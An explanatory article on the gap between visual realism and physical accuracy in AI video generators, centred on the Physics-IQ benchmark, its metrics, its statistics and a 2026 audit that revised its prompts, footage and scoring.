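# Visual realism without physical correctness in generated video

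## What video generators are trained to do, and what "realistic" can mean

A video generator is a model that produces a video from a text description, a starting image or a starting clip. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 small physical experiments, gave eight video generators the opening of each one, and compared the generated continuations with the rest of the footage. In one experiment, a burning match is lowered into a glass of water and goes out. In the continuation by Runway Gen 3, a commercial generator, a candle appears out of nowhere as soon as the flame touches the water, and the match lights it. Every frame is sharp and looks filmed, but the sequence of events is physically impossible.

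The clip does well on visual realism and badly on physical accuracy. Visual realism is how hard it is to tell a generated video from a filmed one by its look. Physical accuracy is how closely the events in the video match what would happen, judged against a filmed reference or an equation, or by a viewer. "Realistic" can refer to either. When Runway (2025) announced its later model Gen-4.5, it promised "cinematic, photorealistic outputs" and supported the claim with 1,247 Elo points on a public text-to-video ranking. Elo is a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons. It reflects which clips won but not why, so a model can score high even if its videos contain a good deal of bad physics.

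The two properties overlap somewhat to the eye, because a bad enough physical error also makes a video look wrong. In its November 2026 comparison of four video models, *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, the Chinese technology outlet DoNews wrote that viewers most readily spot fight scenes as fake, because blows look limp when a model gets the physics wrong. In the candle clip, though, the error is entirely in the order of events, so no single frame shows it.

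### How a generator learns

Most current generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from real videos and then make new ones by starting from noise alone. *Veo*, Google's technical report on its Veo 3 generator, calls diffusion the "de facto standard" for image, audio and video models. Engineers first train an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a video into a much smaller set of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder rebuilds the video from it. Engineers then train the diffusion model on latents, which Google says is more efficient than training on raw pixels.

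The second part trains the generator. The training program takes a real video, encodes it as a latent, and mixes in random noise. The network receives the noisy latent, usually with a text caption, and predicts the clean one. A number called the loss measures the error in this prediction. The program then adjusts the network slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process over a very large collection of videos.

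To make a new video, the same network starts from pure noise instead of a noisy version of an existing video. It removes some of the noise, takes the result as its next input, and repeats this until the latent is clean. The decoder then turns the latent into frames. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes the same procedure for Sora, the company's first video generator, and adds that Sora cuts the latent into small blocks of space and time ("patches") and learns to predict clean patches from noisy ones.

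Some generators don't use diffusion and instead treat video the way a language model treats text. *VideoPoet* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) converts each clip into a sequence of discrete visual tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 262,144 codes. A 17-frame clip at 128 by 128 pixels, a little over two seconds long, has about 278,000 pixels and becomes 1,280 tokens. A language model learns to predict the tokens one after another, and a decoder maps its output back to pixels. The training data consisted of roughly a billion images with text and 270 million videos.

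In all of these designs, the target is the picture itself. A latent is a code from which a decoder can rebuild the frames, and a token is one item from a finite list of such codes, so a network that predicts them correctly has reproduced the picture, minus whatever the compression discarded. The term pixel-level objective covers raw pixels, latents and visual tokens. None of these objectives directly measures momentum, the number of objects in a scene, or the effect of water on a flame. These affect the loss only through the pixels they change. The grouping is a little coarse, because an encoder may discard fine texture that a loss on raw pixels would count, which changes how much different mistakes add to the loss. Pixel-level objectives exclude those of latent-prediction models such as V-JEPA, which learn to predict learned features of the hidden parts of a video rather than their pixels.

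### Starting from a frame or from a clip

A text prompt leaves most of a scene unspecified, so comparing a generated video with a filmed one requires specifying how the generated one begins. Image-to-video generation continues from one still frame, while multiframe generation continues from several consecutive frames, which also show motion. VideoPoet was trained on both as separate tasks. In each, the given frames form the first part of the token sequence, and the loss applies only to the tokens after them.

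The difference matters for physics because a still frame does not show how fast or in which direction an object is moving. A ball in mid-air may be rising or falling, and a pendulum at the bottom of its swing may be going either way. An image-to-video model has to guess, and a wrong guess about direction breaks no physical law. Motamed and colleagues therefore expected multiframe models to do better. They also chose the last given frame of each scene by hand to make sure it contained enough information. In a scene with a row of dominoes, for example, the first domino has begun to tip but has not yet touched the second. Runway Gen 3 received only that one frame and a written description of the scene that did not reveal the outcome. Missing information about the match's speed might explain why its flame goes out too early or too late in a generated video, but not why a candle appears.

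### Two expectations about learning from prediction

Some people argue that a model cannot predict video well without learning physics. Motamed and colleagues report their reasoning: the next frame of a scene depends on how objects move, on things falling down and not up, and on how juice changes the colour of water when someone pours it in, so a model that predicts the frame must have learned something equivalent to these regularities. Proponents point to language models, which learn grammar and much else just by being trained to predict the next piece of text, and to theories of perception, from Helmholtz onwards, in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input.

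OpenAI stated the expectation most boldly in 2024, when it called the scaling of video models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world." Its evidence was a set of abilities that nobody had built into Sora. Objects kept their shape as the camera moved around them, people often persisted after being blocked from view, and a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas. OpenAI described these abilities as "purely phenomena of scale" and inferred that more scale would bring more of them. It acknowledged in the same report that Sora did not model glass shattering accurately, that eating did not always change the food, and that objects sometimes appeared spontaneously. On its product page, OpenAI went further and presented Sora as a foundation for models that can "understand and simulate the real world". The company later shut Sora down. In November 2026, DoNews'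 *AI视频生成没有「终局」* reported that a restart seemed likely about half a year after the closure.

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of Veo 3, makes the broadest later case for this side. "Zero-shot" means that the model is given instructions for a task without being trained on it. The researchers gave Veo 3 a starting image and a prompt for each of 62 tasks, generated twelve videos per task, and judged by eye how many succeeded. They say the model has begun to grasp physics, among other things. The table converts some of their success rates into numbers of clips.

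| Event in the prompt | Successful clips out of 12 |
|---|---|
| A mirror-polished metal sphere rolls through a room | 12 |
| A person lays a vase on its side | 12 |
| A glass sphere rolls through a room, inverting the view behind it | 11 |
| A hand lets go of a rock (buoyancy) | 10 |
| A person drapes a silk scarf over a vase | 8 |
| A hand lets go of a bottle cap (buoyancy) | 7 |
| Objects fall on Earth | 6 |
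| Objects fall on the Moon | 6 |
| A Bunsen burner comes on (flammability) | 3 |

The clips show reflection and refraction, which concern how a surface looks at each moment, almost perfectly. They do much worse on falling and burning, where they must show what happens next, although the vase and the rock are exceptions. Twelve clips is a small sample, so six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters.

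Wiedemer and colleagues take any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has an ability, and treat the measured rate as a lower bound because a better prompt might raise it. This is a fair way to test whether a model can ever do a task, but a weak test of whether it follows a physical law, which holds in every case. Their own list of failures includes a glass that falls, does not break and then sets itself upright, and two colliding objects that pause at the moment of impact before an invisible force pushes them together. Google's service also passes every prompt through a language model that rewrites it, so the knowledge that a rock sinks could come from the rewritten text rather than the video model. The researchers checked that a language model alone could not reliably solve three of their reasoning tasks, but they report no such check for the physics tasks. Their quantitative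 tests leave out physics because, they say, other benchmarks already cover it.

The opposite expectation is that a model trained on a vast amount of footage can produce convincing video by copying what usually appears in similar scenes, without understanding why it appears. Motamed and colleagues saw something like this in early trials with Lumiere, another Google generator. Given a clip of balls colliding on a red pool table, Lumiere turned the table green as soon as it began to generate, presumably because most pool tables in its training data were green.

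Sceptics also argue that a model cannot test causes during training. A child can push a toy and see what happens, but a model is trained only on recorded videos. If two things usually occur together in those videos, training offers no way to separate them and test whether one causes the other. Lit matches and candles often appear together, so a model that has learned the association but not the cause may add a candle when the match comes down. This is one possible explanation of the Runway clip. Motamed and colleagues lean partly the other way. They take additions that fit the scene, such as a candle with a match, as a sign of some understanding.

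The two camps overlap. Robert Geirhos, Priyank Jaini and Kevin Swersky co-wrote both the sceptical-sounding benchmark paper and the enthusiastic one on Veo 3, and Motamed and colleagues say they are optimistic that prediction alone could yield much better physics. They also make a point both camps can accept, that understanding should help a model predict but successful prediction does not guarantee understanding. How much learning to predict improves a model's physics then depends on how much of the loss comes from physical errors.

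Each expectation allows for some correct clips, so correct clips alone cannot show which one is right. Unfamiliar scenes can at least partly settle the question. A model that has only learned how falling dominoes usually look will show the whole row falling, even when there is a rubber duck in the middle of it. Physics-IQ, the benchmark that Motamed and colleagues built from their filmed experiments, relies on such out-of-distribution scenes, meaning scenes unlike the examples seen in training.

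### Why the usual quality scores do not test physics

None of the several standard scores for generated video is enough to determine whether the video is physically correct. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), for example, puts the mean squared error (MSE) between two frames, which is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, on a logarithmic scale: PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX²/MSE), where MAX is the largest possible pixel value. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a ball covers half a percent of the frame, differing from the background by 0.5. If the model draws the ball where it doesn't overlap its correct position, one percent of the pixels are wrong and the MSE is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. Brightening the whole frame by 0.05 also gives an MSE of 0.0025. Both errors therefore give a PSNR of 26 decibels, although only the misplaced ball has to do with physics.

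The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local structure in small windows of the two frames. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares a trained image network's responses to the two frames. Both reflect what people notice better than PSNR does. Motamed and colleagues object that SSIM, like PSNR, is insensitive to whether motion and interactions are correct, and that LPIPS measures perceived similarity rather than plausibility.

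Fréchet video distance (FVD) compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones. It runs both sets through a network trained to recognise actions, summarises the network's responses to each set by their mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½). A lower score is better. Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* that FVD mostly reflects the quality of individual frames, which makes it a weaker test of physics than its use of motion would suggest. The researchers warped one set of videos mildly. They distorted another set slightly less within each frame, but varied the distortion from frame to frame, which produced a flicker that people notice at once. The flickering set got the better score, 310.52 against 317.10.

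*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) traces the bias to the network inside the measure. With the standard network, features tied to appearance make up more of the distance between distorted and real videos than features tied to flicker, and with VideoMAE-v2 the order reverses. Changing the network therefore helps with flicker, but it would probably not help with the candle. A match lighting a candle is ordinary in real videos, and FVD doesn't compare a particular clip with what should have happened after its first frame.

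Preference rankings have the same weakness, because voters can reward a clip for anything they like about it. According to DoNews, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash took first place in both video rankings on the Arena site on 5 November 2026. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) still lists complex physics among the things Google is working to improve in it.

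## Physics-IQ: generated continuations compared with filmed experiments

Motamed, Culp and colleagues used Physics-IQ to score the eight generators on how closely their clips matched the filmed experiments, then measured how easily another AI model could tell the clips from the footage. They found no significant correlation between the two measures. The study first appeared as a 2025 preprint, *Do generative video models learn physical principles from watching videos?* The peer-reviewed version, from the 2026 Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision (WACV), adds two studies with human viewers.

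### The filmed experiments

Solid mechanics accounts for 38 of the 66 experiments, fluid dynamics for 15, optics for 8, thermodynamics for 3 and magnetism for 2. For example, a knife cuts half a tangerine, a basketball falls into a plastic crate, or a paper towel lands in a dish of blue liquid. Three fixed cameras, on the left, in the centre and on the right, filmed each experiment twice under identical conditions, producing 396 eight-second clips. Models continue only the 198 clips from the first takes. The second takes show how much the same experiment varies between runs.

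The first three seconds of each clip are available as input, and the model's continuation has to match the remaining five. Image-to-video models receive only the last frame of the opening, which is chosen by hand and called the switch frame, while multiframe models receive as much of the opening as they can take in. Every model except Stable Video Diffusion, which takes no text, also receives the written description.

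Some Physics-IQ experiments come in pairs that differ in a single object and end differently, so a model that always produces the more common outcome gets one of them wrong. One pair shows a row of dominoes with and without a rubber duck. In the version with the duck, a viewer can work out from the switch frame that the dominoes to the right of the duck will fall and the rest will stay up. In another pair, a kettlebell drops onto a pillow in one experiment and onto a piece of paper in the other.

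It is harder to tell how unusual the other scenes are. One shows a teapot on a turntable, and a model may well have seen many rotating objects. The researchers could say that none of the models they tested had trained on the footage itself, but they have since published the clips, so later models may have trained on them.

Most earlier tests of physical prediction, such as Physion and CLEVRER, use computer-rendered scenes. A model trained on natural footage might fail on these because rendered objects look unfamiliar, regardless of what it has learned about collisions. Real footage avoids this problem, but it also records anything else that moves in front of the camera. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Physics-IQ, reports that such unrelated movement affects some of the reference clips and that some of the written descriptions are unclear.

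### Finding the motion

Because the cameras were fixed and the real outcome had been filmed, Motamed and colleagues could compare the clips using simple measures, which they do not claim as original. These are much simpler than having a vision-language model watch both clips and judge the physics. They decided against that method because such models did not yet notice violations reliably enough.

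The scoring program first finds where things move. It converts every frame to greyscale, blurs it slightly, and averages the first few frames to estimate the background, B. For each new frame f, it updates the background to (1 − α)B + αf, where α sets how quickly the background follows changes in the scene. It then marks every pixel where f differs from B by more than a threshold, removes isolated specks, and closes small gaps. The result is a black-and-white video called a motion mask, in which white pixels show where and when something moves.

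The mask marks only where brightness has changed. A shadow sliding along a wall counts as motion, and so does liquid darkening as dye spreads through it, so one procedure can cover optics and fluids as well as solid objects. But the mask does not show what is moving. If a generated hand crosses the same area as a filmed ball, the two masks may be much the same.

Three of the four metrics compare the mask of the generated clip with the mask of the filmed one using intersection over union (IoU), the area where two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match.

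Spatial IoU measures whether motion happens in the right places. The program combines each clip's masks into one map of every pixel that moved at any time, then computes the IoU of the two maps. Spatiotemporal IoU also accounts for timing by comparing the masks frame by frame and averaging the results. Weighted spatial IoU uses maps of how often each pixel moved. It equals Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ), where aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of frames in which pixel i moves in the real and the generated clip. The weighting distinguishes a pendulum, which sweeps the same area repeatedly, from a ball that rolls through it once.

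A simple example shows how differently the three metrics score the same mistake. Suppose a ball crosses ten cells of a picture, one cell per frame, and the mask marks only the cell the ball is in.

| Generated continuation | Spatial IoU | Spatiotemporal IoU | Weighted spatial IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ball sets off two frames late | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| The ball rolls at half speed | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
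| The ball rolls correctly, but a candle flickers in one other cell throughout | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At half speed, for example, the ball reaches only five of the ten cells and spends two frames in each. The sum of the minima is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the sum of the maxima is 5 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, and the weighted IoU is a third. The metrics measure distance from the footage, and a large distance need not be a serious physical error. A late start reduces the spatiotemporal IoU to zero without breaking any physical law. The spatial IoU hardly changes when a candle appears from nowhere, even though that is impossible.

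The remaining metric, mean squared error (MSE), compares the full frames pixel by pixel, without the masks. It captures errors in appearance, such as an object changing colour. Motamed and colleagues describe it as a very strict requirement because it is sensitive both to how objects look and to how they interact.

### The combined score

Two takes of the same experiment don't match perfectly, because friction varies a little, a hand lets go slightly differently, and a chaotic splash never repeats exactly. Compared with the first takes, the second takes average a spatial IoU of 0.678, a spatiotemporal IoU of 0.535, a weighted spatial IoU of 0.577 and an MSE of 0.002. Motamed and colleagues call this difference the physical variance and treat it as the best a model can reasonably achieve. They scale the Physics-IQ score so that a second take gets 100.

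As Rädsch and colleagues write out the formula, the score is

100 × [⅓ (S/S₂ + T/T₂ + W/W₂) − (E − E₂)]

where S, T and W are the model's average spatial, spatiotemporal and weighted spatial IoU, E is its average MSE, and the subscript 2 marks the same quantities for the second takes. The program raises anything below 0 to 0 and lowers anything above 100 to 100.

The audit's appendix shows how the highest score at the time was calculated. The score came from a method that uses a latent-prediction model to steer a video generator towards more plausible clips. With all metrics multiplied by 100, the calculation is 100/3 × (43.9/66.4 + 33.9/53.2 + 33.9/56.9) − (0.5 − 0.2). The three ratios are 66.1%, 63.7% and 59.6%. Their mean is 63.1, and subtracting 0.3 gives 62.8. The appendix gives 62.6, a difference that rounding in the inputs can just about explain.

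The example also shows that the MSE has little effect on the combined score, which in practice depends almost entirely on where and when things move. Here the MSE lowers a score of about 63 by 0.3 points. A model that changes the colour of objects would incur a heavy penalty on the MSE, as Motamed and colleagues say, but only a small one on the combined score. Suppose a model recolours half the picture, as Lumiere did with the pool table, and the affected pixels change by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The MSE is then 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, ten times the physical variance, but the combined score falls by less than two points. If the colour changes right at the start, the motion masks may miss it too, because the program takes its background from the first frames.

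A score of 100 means that the generated clips match the first takes as well as the second takes do. This is a sensible ceiling for a model that is given the starting conditions. The second take repeats the speeds of the first, but an image-to-video model isn't given those speeds and would lose points for getting them wrong even if its physics were perfect. Rädsch and colleagues point out more generally that the benchmark treats the filmed outcome as the only correct one, so a plausible clip with a different outcome can get a low score. They add that the benchmark doesn't check whether energy or momentum stays constant.

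Motamed and colleagues write that none of the Physics-IQ metrics directly measures a physical quantity, and that all of them are proxies that nobody should use in isolation. In their tests, for example, Stable Video Diffusion scored in the same range as Lumiere, Pika and Sora on spatial IoU, even though it often invented objects and moved things implausibly.

### The scores of early 2025

The table gives each model's score, two of the metrics used to calculate it, and the share of clips that a language model correctly identified as generated. The realism test described below is based on that share.

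| Model | Physics-IQ score | Spatial IoU | Spatiotemporal IoU | Clips identified as generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second take (physical variance) | 100.0 | 0.678 | 0.535 | – |
| VideoPoet (multiframe) | 29.5 | 0.204 | 0.164 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere (multiframe) | 23.0 | 0.170 | 0.155 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 (image-to-video) | 22.8 | 0.201 | 0.115 | 74.8% |
| VideoPoet (image-to-video) | 20.3 | 0.141 | 0.126 | 85.4% |
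| Lumiere (image-to-video) | 19.0 | 0.113 | 0.173 | 79.8% |
| Stable Video Diffusion (image-to-video) | 14.8 | 0.132 | 0.076 | 81.3% |
| Pika 1.0 (image-to-video) | 13.0 | 0.140 | 0.041 | 80.5% |
| Sora (image-to-video) | 10.0 | 0.138 | 0.047 | 55.6% |

These scores are historical, and the 62.6 in the worked example is already more than twice the best of them. At the time, the gap between the generators and reality was very large. The best of the eight, VideoPoet with several starting frames, scored less than a third of what a second take scores.

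Small differences in the table are probably due to chance. Rädsch and colleagues later had six newer models generate all 198 clips four times, and each model's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 2.2 points. Chance could therefore easily explain the 0.2 points between Lumiere and Runway, or the 1.3 points between the image-to-video versions of VideoPoet and Lumiere. The broad order is more robust, since ranking the models by their average position on the four metrics gives nearly the same list, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

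The multiframe versions scored higher than the image-to-video versions of the same model, as the researchers had expected: 29.5 against 20.3 for VideoPoet, and 23.0 against 19.0 for Lumiere. Some of the image-to-video models' shortfall therefore comes from missing information rather than bad physics. However, the image-to-video version of Lumiere has the best spatiotemporal IoU in the table, better than its multiframe version, even though its input contained no motion.

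Motamed and colleagues observe that the models predict where things happen much better than when. The pattern is clear except, again, in Lumiere's image-to-video version. Runway almost equals the multiframe VideoPoet on location but falls well behind it on timing. Pika and Sora put motion in roughly the right places about as often as most of the others, but their spatiotemporal IoU is less than a tenth of the physical variance. A model would produce numbers like these if it had learned where a ball usually rolls but not how fast, or if it had learned motion well but started from a still frame, which doesn't show the ball's speed.

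No model came close to solving any area of physics. On the benchmark's website, Motamed and colleagues say that models tend to do better on fluids than on solid mechanics. The multiframe VideoPoet convincingly showed paint being smeared across a glass plate but failed with the basketball and the crate. Runway correctly showed red liquid being poured over a rubber duck but failed to show the tangerine being cut. The scoring may favour fluids somewhat. A spreading liquid covers a large area, so a generated video can overlap with much of it while getting the details wrong, but a small ball that strays by its own width doesn't overlap with the real one at all. The benchmark has only three experiments on heat and two on magnetism, so it provides almost no evidence about how well models handle those fields.

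Sora came last, although its videos were often the most attractive. They frequently cut to another camera angle even though the prompt asked for a static shot, and this lowered their scores. After a cut, almost every pixel differs from the frame before, so the motion mask fills with white, the union grows and the IoU falls sharply, even if every object in the new shot behaves correctly. Motamed and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained Sora to make artistic videos, and they expect that a version that followed the instruction would score substantially higher. They kept the strict scoring on purpose because they think a benchmark in a field prone to hype should err on the side of caution. Strict scoring protects against overrating a model, but it is less helpful for comparing the physics of two models when only one of them tends to cut.

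### Gemini as the judge of realism

The researchers also wanted to know why clips from such models look so convincing online. To measure visual realism, they showed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a multimodal language model from Google, a filmed clip and a generated clip of the same experiment in random order, and asked it to pick the generated one. Psychologists use this method, the two-alternative forced choice, with human subjects. It needs no rating scale, so it doesn't matter whether the judge is lenient or severe. A judge who only guesses is right half the time, so an accuracy near 50% means the generated clips look real to that judge.

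The prompt describes the task as sorting a collection of mixed-up real and computer-generated videos. It includes a promised $100 tip for good work, with instructions to explain the reasoning before answering. Gemini was right in 86.9% of cases for multiframe Lumiere, 74.8% for Runway and 55.6% for Sora. If Gemini judged one pair for each of the 198 clips, the Sora result is 110 correct answers. Guessing would give 99 on average, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

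Motamed and colleagues found that the reasons Gemini gave for its judgments were often wrong or unrelated to the clips, even when its answer was correct. They compare these reasons to the explanations people make up after the fact for their own decisions. Sora's result is puzzling because many of its clips cut to another angle, which the filmed clips in Physics-IQ never do. The cuts alone should have shown that those clips were generated.

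Resolution may also have influenced the results. VideoPoet and Lumiere normally generate a small video and then enlarge it with a separate model. The researchers skipped the enlargement because the small version is enough for testing physics. VideoPoet's clips were therefore 128 by 224 pixels and Lumiere's 128 by 128, while Runway's were 1280 by 768. A blurry clip is easy to spot next to sharp footage. The researchers blurred all the videos in their later studies with people to reduce this bias, but they describe no such step for Gemini. Four of the eight realism figures could therefore partly reflect resolution.

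The test also allows Gemini to consider more than how the picture looks, and an impossible event is an excellent reason to call a clip generated. A more perceptive judge would use such clues, so physical accuracy would directly affect the measure of realism.

### What eight models can show about a correlation

Motamed and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of r = −0.46 (p = .249) between the two measures. Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

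The reported correlation of −0.46 means that, among these eight models, the ones whose clips looked more real to Gemini tended to have worse physics. The correlation between Gemini's accuracy and the Physics-IQ scores in the table is +0.46, because higher accuracy means that the clips look more fake. The paper's scatterplot shows accuracy on an inverted vertical axis, so the most realistic models appear at the top.

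The p-value means that if there were no relationship, about a quarter of samples of this size would still show a correlation at least this strong, whether positive or negative. The result is therefore no reason to believe that the relationship is negative or that there is none, although the study is often presented as showing the latter. The abstract calls physical understanding "unrelated to visual realism". Rädsch and colleagues, who say that the finding has shaped later work, describe the two as "largely uncorrelated".

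With eight points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 in either direction to count as significant at the usual 5% level. The range of values compatible with the data follows from Fisher's transformation, which turns r into a quantity that is roughly normally distributed:

- The transformed value is artanh(−0.46) = −0.50.
- Its standard error is 1/√(8 − 3) = 0.45, so the 95% interval runs from −1.37 to 0.38.
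- Transforming back gives an interval for r from about −0.88 to 0.36.

The data don't demonstrate a link between realism and physical accuracy, but they don't rule one out. The true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. A test of only eight models would also miss most relationships of a realistic size. Even with a substantial true correlation of 0.5, it would produce a significant result only about one time in four.

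The interval seems to rule out a strong positive correlation, but this depends on Sora, which has by far the most realistic clips and the lowest physics score. Without Sora, the correlation for the other seven models changes sign, to about +0.21, with an interval from −0.64 to 0.83. Those seven models are therefore compatible with almost any relationship, including a strong positive one. Sora's physics score is also the least reliable in the plot, because camera cuts lowered it. Sora's tendency to ignore camera instructions could account for much of the −0.46 correlation.

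The sample of eight is closer to six separate cases, because VideoPoet and Lumiere each appear twice, once with a single starting frame and once with several. The two versions of each model share much of their design.

The study's narrower claim, that visual realism does not imply physical accuracy, still holds because one good counterexample is enough to establish it, and Runway's clip of the match and the candle is one. The correlation was meant to show whether developers who make their models' videos look more realistic can usually expect better physics too, but eight models are too few to answer that question.

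### What human viewers preferred

The WACV version adds two small studies to test whether the Physics-IQ score agrees with human judgement. Five doctoral students in computer science, none of them involved in the research, compared pairs of clips side by side and chose the one that looked more physically plausible. The clips came from 25 randomly chosen experiments.

In one study, students compared generated clips with the real footage. Each student judged 40 pairs, which gave 25 judgements per model. The students preferred Runway's clip to the footage twice and image-to-video VideoPoet's once, and they never preferred a clip from the other six models. This result agrees with the large gap between the models and the second takes, and it doesn't depend on motion masks or on matching one particular outcome.

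It also casts doubt on Gemini's result for Sora. The students chose the footage over Sora's clip in all 25 cases, after blurring, while Gemini could barely tell the two apart, with an accuracy of 55.6%. The students were judging physics, whereas Gemini was judging which clip was generated, and a clip can look real and still show implausible events. But anyone who can always tell which of two clips has the better physics can use that to identify the generated one. Sora's clips were therefore probably much easier for these viewers to identify than for Gemini.

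In the other study, Motamed and colleagues paired the models by Physics-IQ rank, first against eighth, second against seventh and so on. Each student judged 20 pairs.

| Higher Physics-IQ score | Lower Physics-IQ score | Judgements for each |
|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen 3 | Stable Video Diffusion | 22 to 3 |
| VideoPoet (multiframe) | Sora | 19 to 6 |
| Lumiere (multiframe) | Pika 1.0 | 16 to 9 |
| VideoPoet (image-to-video) | Lumiere (image-to-video) | 10 to 15 |

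The researchers conclude that human preferences broadly align with the score, and 67 of the 100 judgements favoured the higher-ranked model. Only the results for Runway and for the multiframe VideoPoet are too lopsided to attribute to chance. If viewers had no preference, a split of 16 to 9 or wider would occur in nearly a quarter of such comparisons. The one pair that went against the ranking were neighbours only 1.3 points apart, so that result is weak evidence against the score.

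The comparison between VideoPoet and Sora is the most relevant result for separating visual realism from correct physics. Students preferred VideoPoet's physics by 19 to 6, even though Gemini rated Sora's clips as far more realistic. The students' preference supports Sora's low physics score from the motion masks, although sudden cuts may also have put them off Sora's clips. The students were not asked which clip looked more real, so the evidence on realism comes only from Gemini.

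## The 2026 audit of Physics-IQ and how newer models score

By 2026, developers were quoting Physics-IQ scores when they released new models and adjusting their methods to raise them. OpenAI reported a score for its video generator Sora 2, and a computer vision conference held a Physics-IQ competition in 2025. In June 2026, Rädsch and colleagues published an audit of the benchmark, with two of its creators, Priyank Jaini and Robert Geirhos, as advisers. The auditors found faults in the written prompts, the reference footage and the way the score combines the clips, and corrected them in a new version called Physics-IQ Verified. The corrected prompts and footage are available as Anates Labs' *Physics-IQ Verified Dataset*. Two of the auditors work at Anates Labs, which also runs the new leaderboard.

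### Unclear prompts, stray movement and uneven weights

Rädsch and colleagues think a prompt should let someone who also has the starting frame predict the outcome with confidence, without giving the outcome away. By this standard, 69 of the 198 prompts (34.8%) were unclear. Some were wrong, such as one that described a paintbrush as rotating on a rotating platform. Others mixed up events before the starting frame with events after it, or left out something that decides the outcome. In one experiment, for example, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck, but the prompt didn't indicate the ball's speed. When HunyuanVideo 1.5, an open video model, continued the scene, its ball stopped. The corrected prompt adds that the ball hits the duck, which roughly settles the speed but also gives away part of the outcome.

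The researchers also rewrote every prompt, clear or not, to fit a template based on advice from each model's maker. The original prompts specified a "static shot with no camera movement". Because many models handle negations badly, the new prompts describe a locked-off shot with a fixed frame. The researchers also added two lines, one requesting a realistic scientific demonstration and the other limiting the scene to the objects and actions described. They added the second line in response to clips like one from Wan 2.2, another open model. The clip was supposed to show a rubber duck standing on a table, but the model added a hand that interacted with it.

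In 59 clips (29.8%), the reference footage contains movement that is not part of the physical event being tested. Some of this movement is predictable, such as a turntable that keeps turning after it has set off the event, and some is accidental, such as the wobble of the grabber that releases a falling object. The motion masks include both the grabber and the object, so a model could lose points for failing to predict the wobble. The researchers removed such movement by freezing pixels, either across the whole picture after the event or in one region during it. They changed 27.1% of the frames that contained motion.

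The audit reports that 57.6% of clips have at least one of the two problems. Its own counts give 108 clips, or 54.5% (69 with one problem plus 59 with the other, minus the 20 with both).

The score is flawed because it adds up each metric over all the clips before dividing by the total for the second takes. Suppose two takes of a rolling ball overlap with an IoU of 0.9, and two takes of a splash with an IoU of only 0.3. The ball then accounts for three quarters of the second takes' total of 1.2. A model that does as well as the second take on the ball but gets the splash entirely wrong scores 75, while a model that does the reverse scores 25. The combined score also doesn't show which experiments a model fails.

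The Verified score compares each clip with its own second take:

clip score = 100 × ¼ [min(1, S/S₂) + min(1, T/T₂) + min(1, W/W₂) + min(1, E₂/E)]

The letters mean the same as in the original formula, but the values are now for a single clip. The minimum stops an unusually good value on one metric from making up for a bad one elsewhere. The benchmark score is the average over the 198 clips, so both models in the example get 50.

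The formula also gives the MSE far more influence. Recolouring half the picture lowered the score by less than two points under the original formula. It makes the MSE about ten times that of a typical second take, so the last term now drops from 1 to 0.1 and the clip loses 22.5 points. But an otherwise perfect clip that is too bright by 5% of the brightness range now loses about 5 points, although it breaks no physical law.

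### What each correction changed

Rädsch and colleagues tested the corrections on six image-to-video models. Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano are open, while OpenAI's Sora 2, xAI's Grok Imagine Video and Pruna AI's P-Video are closed. Each model generated all 198 clips four times with the original prompts and four times with the new ones, for a total of 9,504 clips. They scored every set against both versions of the footage and with both formulas, so the effect of each correction can be measured separately.

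| Model | Original benchmark | New prompts only | Cleaned footage only | New formula only | All three (Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 | 30.6 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 32.1 | 28.9 | 33.3 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 33.5 | 31.1 | 39.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 27.8 | 19.7 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 25.3 | 12.4 | 16.7 | 26.5 |
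| P-Video | 22.5 | 23.7 | 20.6 | 26.4 | 25.3 |

The new prompts raised the scores of every model except Wan 2.2, with gains ranging from 1.2 points for P-Video to 12.6 for Sora 2. Wan 2.2 lost 1.9 points, and the researchers don't explain why. Because they corrected the descriptions and introduced the template at the same time, the trial can't separate the effect of clearer information about the experiment from that of clearer camera instructions.

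Cleaning the footage lowered every score, partly because models had been earning points for movement of the apparatus. The two takes also agree better once the random movements are gone, which raises the standard. Their agreement on spatiotemporal IoU rises by about 17%, so a model's score on that metric falls even if its clips match the footage as well as before. Wan 2.2 lost the most, 4.3 points, and the researchers conclude that some of its lead came from movement unrelated to the physics.

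The new formula raised each score by 2.3 to 4.1 points without changing the ranking. A model that goes from 30 on the original benchmark to 33 on Verified may therefore not have improved.

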